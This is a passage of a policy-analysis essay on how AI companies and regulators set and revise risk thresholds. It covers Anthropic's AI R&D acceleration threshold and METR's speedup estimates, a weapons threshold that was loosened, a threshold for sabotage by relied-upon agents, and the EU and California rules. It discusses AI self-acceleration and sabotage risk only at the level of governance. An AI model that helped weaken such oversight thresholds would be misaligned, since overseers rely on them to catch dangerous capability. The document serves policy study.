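- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The baseline is now either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

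The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, if progress is measured on the same scale, because the fastest stretch of a period can't be slower than its average. Suppose progress averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, reached 12 points a year in its fastest stretch without AI's help, and now runs at 20. That is 2.5 times the old baseline but only 1.7 times the new one, so the same measurements can now lead to a different decision. The change makes sense, though, because the threshold is meant to detect AI's own contribution, and an average over slower years would also count other causes of faster progress.

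Anthropic has also raised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that the models did not meet the old one.

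### How much has Anthropic's progress sped up?

Anthropic's February risk report was its first attempt to show that it was below the acceleration threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. SiliconANGLE reported that by August, Anthropic still believed it had not met the threshold but was less confident.

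METR then had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

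The measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other data and methods give different results.

| Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 |
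| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR, with newer models that Anthropic has not released |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, across alternative analysis choices |
| 1.4 | METR, with models from all developers |

Much of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from the choice of models. METR says its figure is higher because it includes recent internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

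The result also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true baseline were 10 per cent higher, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to 1.7, while a baseline 10 per cent lower would raise it to 2.1, which is over the threshold. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate overall improvement.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, with substantial uncertainty. That share easily satisfies the policy's condition about automated research, but it makes the doubling harder to reach. If other factors account for the remaining fifth, progress without AI's help would have risen to about 1.18 times the old rate. Since version 3.4 also compares progress with the rate expected without AI, the relevant ratio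 would be the total speedup of 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. By this reading, if AI's share stayed the same, the total speedup would have to reach about 2.7 before AI had doubled the rate. This calculation assumes that the effects of AI and other factors simply add up, which they may not, but it shows that a total speedup close to 2 isn't enough to establish whether AI has doubled the rate.

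Employees' reports of their own productivity are an even worse guide. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these estimates very little weight, because employees put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. Anthropic's policy likewise distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the rate of progress. If the threshold were doubled productivity, Anthropic's models would have crossed it long ago according to these estimates.

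### The model and the company

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the acceleration threshold, but that this assessment is uncertain. The next day, the company amended the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing to say it had met the threshold. The company explained that this judgement rested on its general pace of improvement and the models it expects to build, and not on what it had observed in its current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true.

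They can both be true because calculating a rate of progress takes scores from at least two models in a series. The policy also allows Anthropic to count progress it expects. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and a company gains 17 points in the year up to its latest release. Its observed rate is 1.7 times the normal one. It expects its next model, six months later, to add another 13 points. That would make 30 points in eighteen months, or 20 a year, which is double the normal rate. The company can then say that its latest model does not show a doubling but that it expects one.

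The mix of models that researchers use could widen the gap further. Anthropic's staff work with internal models that the public doesn't have, so the company's progress can accelerate even if a released model contributes little. The company's rate of progress is like an aggregate misbehaviour rate, which can be above a cutoff while one of its parts is below it.

Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and accuses the company of gaslighting its readers, since METR had reported only days before a speedup of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he adds that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by steady progress, but the internal models could not. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, based on her reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

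This criticism is persuasive about the company, and Anthropic's own filing now reaches the same conclusion. It is weaker about the model, because METR's figure of 1.9 includes systems newer than the released ones, and the system card says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing the research staff. The larger problem is that someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not yet been reached. The system card could have avoided this by giving the verdicts on both the model and the company.

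The timing of the crossing is also disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private version of the August report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

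Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late. Basing the decision on expected progress reduces this delay, but outsiders find expectations much harder to check. Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, or how fast and when it expects them to improve. It also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

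Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised an analysis within weeks of where Anthropic stands against its policy.

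Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. Its plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better testing of safeguards and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protecting model weights from the most capable states, but Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

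### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the same danger

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for acceleration than Anthropic does. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. A company with METR's estimated speedup of 1.9 would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which requires a speedup of five. The framework also includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

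OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, so it doesn't rise as progress speeds up. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its effect relative to 2024 is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A fixed year makes the comparison easier to repeat, although outsiders would still need OpenAI's internal records.

Under the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the relevant level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework has no numerical cutoff for "substantially", so the company could reasonably decide either way on whether a 1.9-fold speedup was substantial.

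Vague wording is common in these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The frameworks earned between 8 and 35 per cent of the available marks, and almost none gave a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate or named a capability at which it would pause development. A company that gives no number can change how much risk it accepts without changing its policy's wording, which makes the change hard for outsiders to detect.

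OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. Company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI calls the framework a living document and is rewriting it now, so the 2025 definitions may change.

### What happens when use changes after release?

Under most of these texts, a new model triggers a review more readily than new uses of an old one. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for another review when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, for example by releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, and the earlier assessment no longer applies. This covers OpenAI's own decisions but doesn't clearly cover a gradual move by customers from chat to coding agents, which can change the risk just as much.

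Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. That would cover an upgrade that led to new uses, but not a change in how customers use the same model.

Anthropic's policy goes further by basing one threshold on use as well as ability. This threshold, listed in a table under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. A company could cross it with an unchanged model by letting the model review more code, run more experiments and manage more of the company's computers. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy, it also planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, which would give it a regular chance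 to notice such changes.

"Heavily" has no numerical definition here. If agents wrote 40 per cent of a company's code in one report and 80 per cent in the next, the company would have to judge whether the threshold lay between the two figures. It could at least publish both percentages and the share of agents' actions that a person or a monitor checks.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a limit of 10²⁵ operations that applies regardless of how a model is used, as well as other criteria that can take use into account. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the limit, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

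The Commission can also designate a model below that limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the size of the training data, the model's access to tools and its number of registered end users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

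These criteria could bring in a small but very popular model that the compute cutoff would miss. However, they count registered users without measuring how those users use the model. Suppose 12,000 businesses use a model for translation, and a year later the same 12,000 use it for agents that control their software. The risk may be many times higher, but the user count hasn't changed. The Commission could still consider the model's new tools under another criterion, but no fixed value would trigger its doing so.

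A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed. The Commission can also change the compute limit and the other criteria through delegated acts, which are faster than a new law. This lets it respond to better algorithms, though a lower limit would cover more models and developers would have less time to prepare.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with changes in use most directly. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems, new tools, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on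 the original tests.

A signatory must generally send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if nothing relevant has changed. The schedule matters because a company may not notice a gradual shift in use. In the invented example, the service passed the cutoff of 15 misbehaviours per 100,000 uses after three months. A check at six months would have found the problem three months late, when the rate was about 18, but a company that waited for a new model might have taken a year or longer to find it.

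The code doesn't define a "material" change in use. A developer could define it using the earlier bound on how far the mix of uses can move a score, and reassess whenever that bound exceeds the distance between the current score and the cutoff.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a compute cutoff of 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A state agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The law regulates how companies and the state revise cutoffs, but it lets companies choose most of the cutoffs in their own frameworks.

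OpenAI addresses legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the compute limits in law. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping them separate lets OpenAI revise its own policy without waiting for legislators. It also means that having a related document for regulators doesn't by itself make a promise in the Preparedness Framework legally binding.

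### Should companies be free to revise their cutoffs?

People who favour fixed commitments argue that they push companies to work urgently on safety. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, describes this as one of the original aims. If a company has said it can't safely train a model above some level without certain protections, it has a reason to build them in time. That reason weakens if the company expects it can change the level.

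Anthropic's record partly supports this worry. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without having done everything it promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. But that policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the original promise had included. The main page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change, although a marked-up document linked there discussed it.

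An outside reader can tell that a company has broken a fixed promise by comparing two dates and two documents. This is harder when the company has revised the promise, because the reader has to find every revision and judge the reasons for it. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The argument for revision is that nobody in 2023 knew which tests would work on the models of 2026. Anthropic says it still can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. It also argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI thinks whether the revision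 does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

METR's review of the August report supports a flexible response when a model crosses a threshold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the acceleration threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. If crossing the threshold had automatically required a halt, the company might have made a large sacrifice to avoid a small risk. A threshold meant as an early warning can reasonably lead to more scrutiny before any halt.

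However, this argument supports choosing a milder response more than moving the threshold. A company could keep the threshold, admit crossing it and explain why the risk is still acceptable. Anthropic did roughly this in its November announcement to investors. For novel weapons, it changed the threshold instead, so the public has no equivalent admission to examine.

### Rules for changing the rules

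One way a company can make convenient changes harder while keeping the ability to correct mistakes is to control who may approve a revision. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to propose a change. The board then had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. These procedures prevent a single manager from changing a threshold before a release, but they include no standard for what counts as a good reason, and the approvers may all want the release to go ahead.

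The company could also publish its revisions well before they take effect. For example, it could wait six months before loosening a threshold but apply a stricter one immediately. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, so under this rule Anthropic would have had to judge its models of 15 July against that version's thresholds or stricter ones. For novel weapons, it would have had to assess whether the models could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Its August report said the models might provide significant uplift, so it would have had difficulty ruling out that they met the threshold. It could then have added safeguards or argued publicly for an exception.

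If the old threshold is too low, a waiting period may subject vetted scientists to needless restrictions for half a year. Someone must also decide whether a change loosens the threshold. That is easy when "significantly help" becomes "functionally substitute", but harder for the acceleration threshold, because both its unit and its baseline changed. An outside reviewer could decide, and treat any unclear case as a loosening.

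Reporting results under both the old and the new cutoff avoids some of this difficulty because neither version has to win. For the earlier invented company whose progress has risen to 20 points a year, the report might look like this:

| Baseline | Points a year | Speedup | Twofold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: average of 2018 to 2024 | 8 | 2.5 | Crossed |
| New: fastest stretch without AI's help | 12 | 1.7 | Not crossed |

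Readers can see immediately that the change of baseline caused the different result. The company would then have to defend the new baseline and couldn't present the result as evidence that progress had slowed. When both versions use the same data, this takes little extra work.

If a company compared each version only with the one before, it would allow the same "risk creep" as a moving baseline, so it should also compare each version with the original. This may become impossible if the original test no longer works or needs data that competitors hold. Anthropic's old measure of the world's most capable model needed such data. A saturated test can still show that a model is above an old cutoff, even if it can't show by how much.

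Neither reform resolves the uncertainty around a measurement such as METR's 1.9. A company should also say in advance which value in the range it will act on. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that promised to act unless the upper end is below 2 must act now, while one that promised to act only when the lower end is above 2 can continue. A company that uses the central estimate can also continue, but the margin is so small that another choice of baseline would reverse the decision. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is compatible with all three rules.

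These rules also depend on someone outside the company seeing the evidence. METR could name the kinds of information Anthropic had removed, which is more than readers usually learn, but readers still could not repeat its analysis. The Next Web reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not yet done so. An auditor with full access could apply the old and new thresholds to the same private data and publish only the two results.
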